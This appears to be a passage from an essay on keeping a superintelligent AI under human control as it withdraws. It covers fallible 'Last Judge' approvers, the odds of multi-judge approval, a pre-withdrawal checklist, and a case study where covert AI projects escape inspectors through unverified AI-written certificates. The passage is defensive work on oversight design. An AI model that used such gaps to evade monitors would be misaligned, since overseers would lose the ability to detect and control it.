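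A judge may also be wrong, or no longer have any say when the decision comes. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* points out that the switch could fail, that reckless people could remove it, and that sensible people could disable it after several refusals because they think it is broken and fear a rival project. The essay's main concern is a judge whose mind is itself the result of extrapolation, because the same mistaken assumption could then corrupt both the AI's goals and the judge who is supposed to notice. The planners should choose an ordinary person and make sure the AI does not write the whole briefing. The essay also compares the judge to a seatbelt, which becomes dangerous if a driver thinks it protects against every crash.

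Three judges who must all agree would be safer than one. If each independently has a 10% chance of approving an unsafe plan, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. If each also has a 10% chance of refusing a safe plan, they would block 27% of safe plans, which is acceptable while the AI can stay in place. The judges would need separate advisers, because judges who read the same misleading report are likely to make the same mistake.

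Yudkowsky's rule that people should trust nothing until they have seen it work better than they do also applies to the judges. The planners could first give the judges old or invented plans, some with serious hidden flaws, and compare their decisions with those of people who did not use the same procedure. The rule is harder to apply to the safeguards, which may never work as well as a superintelligent AI, so the successors should instead require them to meet the agreed risk limit. Yudkowsky also warned that people may trust each part of a system and still have no reason to trust the whole, so the final drills should test all the safeguards together.

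### A checklist for the irreversible step

The judges should refuse if the answer to any of these questions is no:

- Did the planners fix the risk limit, the tests and the number of permitted retries before seeing any results?
- Does the safety case meet the limit even when its least certain assumptions are wrong by a factor of three?
- Have the successors passed a full series of drills at every stage, with at least half designed independently of the AI?
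- Did they find each planted project early enough to stop it, and did they actually stop it?
- Do the safeguards work when one of them is switched off?
- Has somebody explained every miss and every real attempt, and looked for a shared cause?
- Are the staff people who learned the work from other people, and is their funding secure?
- Do the safeguards still work against today's algorithms and chips?
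- Have the successors passed every test without counting on recall?
- Is keeping the sealed copy now more dangerous than destroying it?

If only the last answer is no, the safeguards may be sound and the AI can simply stay sealed.

### A case in which one failed test stops the withdrawal

Suppose the successors have run the safeguards for twelve years, and for the last five the AI has only observed. Nobody has found a covert project in that time, and the AI reports none. Before they seal the AI, the planners require the inspectors to detect more than 95% of projects at least three months before completion. They allow up to three series of drills, so each series has 80 drills and permits no misses.

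The inspectors find 76 of the 80 projects in time. This shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 89%, though some officials point out that 76 of 80 is exactly 95%. The series had already failed at the first miss, and the teams ran the remaining tests only to learn how large the problem was.

All four missed teams had hidden their training runs in a city of uploaded minds. Software written by the AI certified the city's computing jobs, and the inspectors accepted its certificates without checking them. A builder who discovered this gap could exploit it every time. In the earlier three-factor model, if one attempt in five used the gap and the inspectors caught all the others, the yearly risk would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.10, or 1%.

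The planners stop the withdrawal and return to stage 1, where the AI checks the city's jobs again. One official proposes dropping the four drills as unrealistic, but the planners had approved their designs in advance. Another wants to repeat only those four, which would test the repair but not show whether it had created a new gap. An independent group writes a second checker, and the AI may criticise it but not write any of the code.

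The repair takes two years. New teams then run another 80 drills, ten at a time, and the inspectors find every project. Stage 2 restarts from the beginning, with one permitted series left. The repair and the second series have delayed the retirement by six years, and people who wanted to govern themselves have had to accept the AI's supervision throughout that time.
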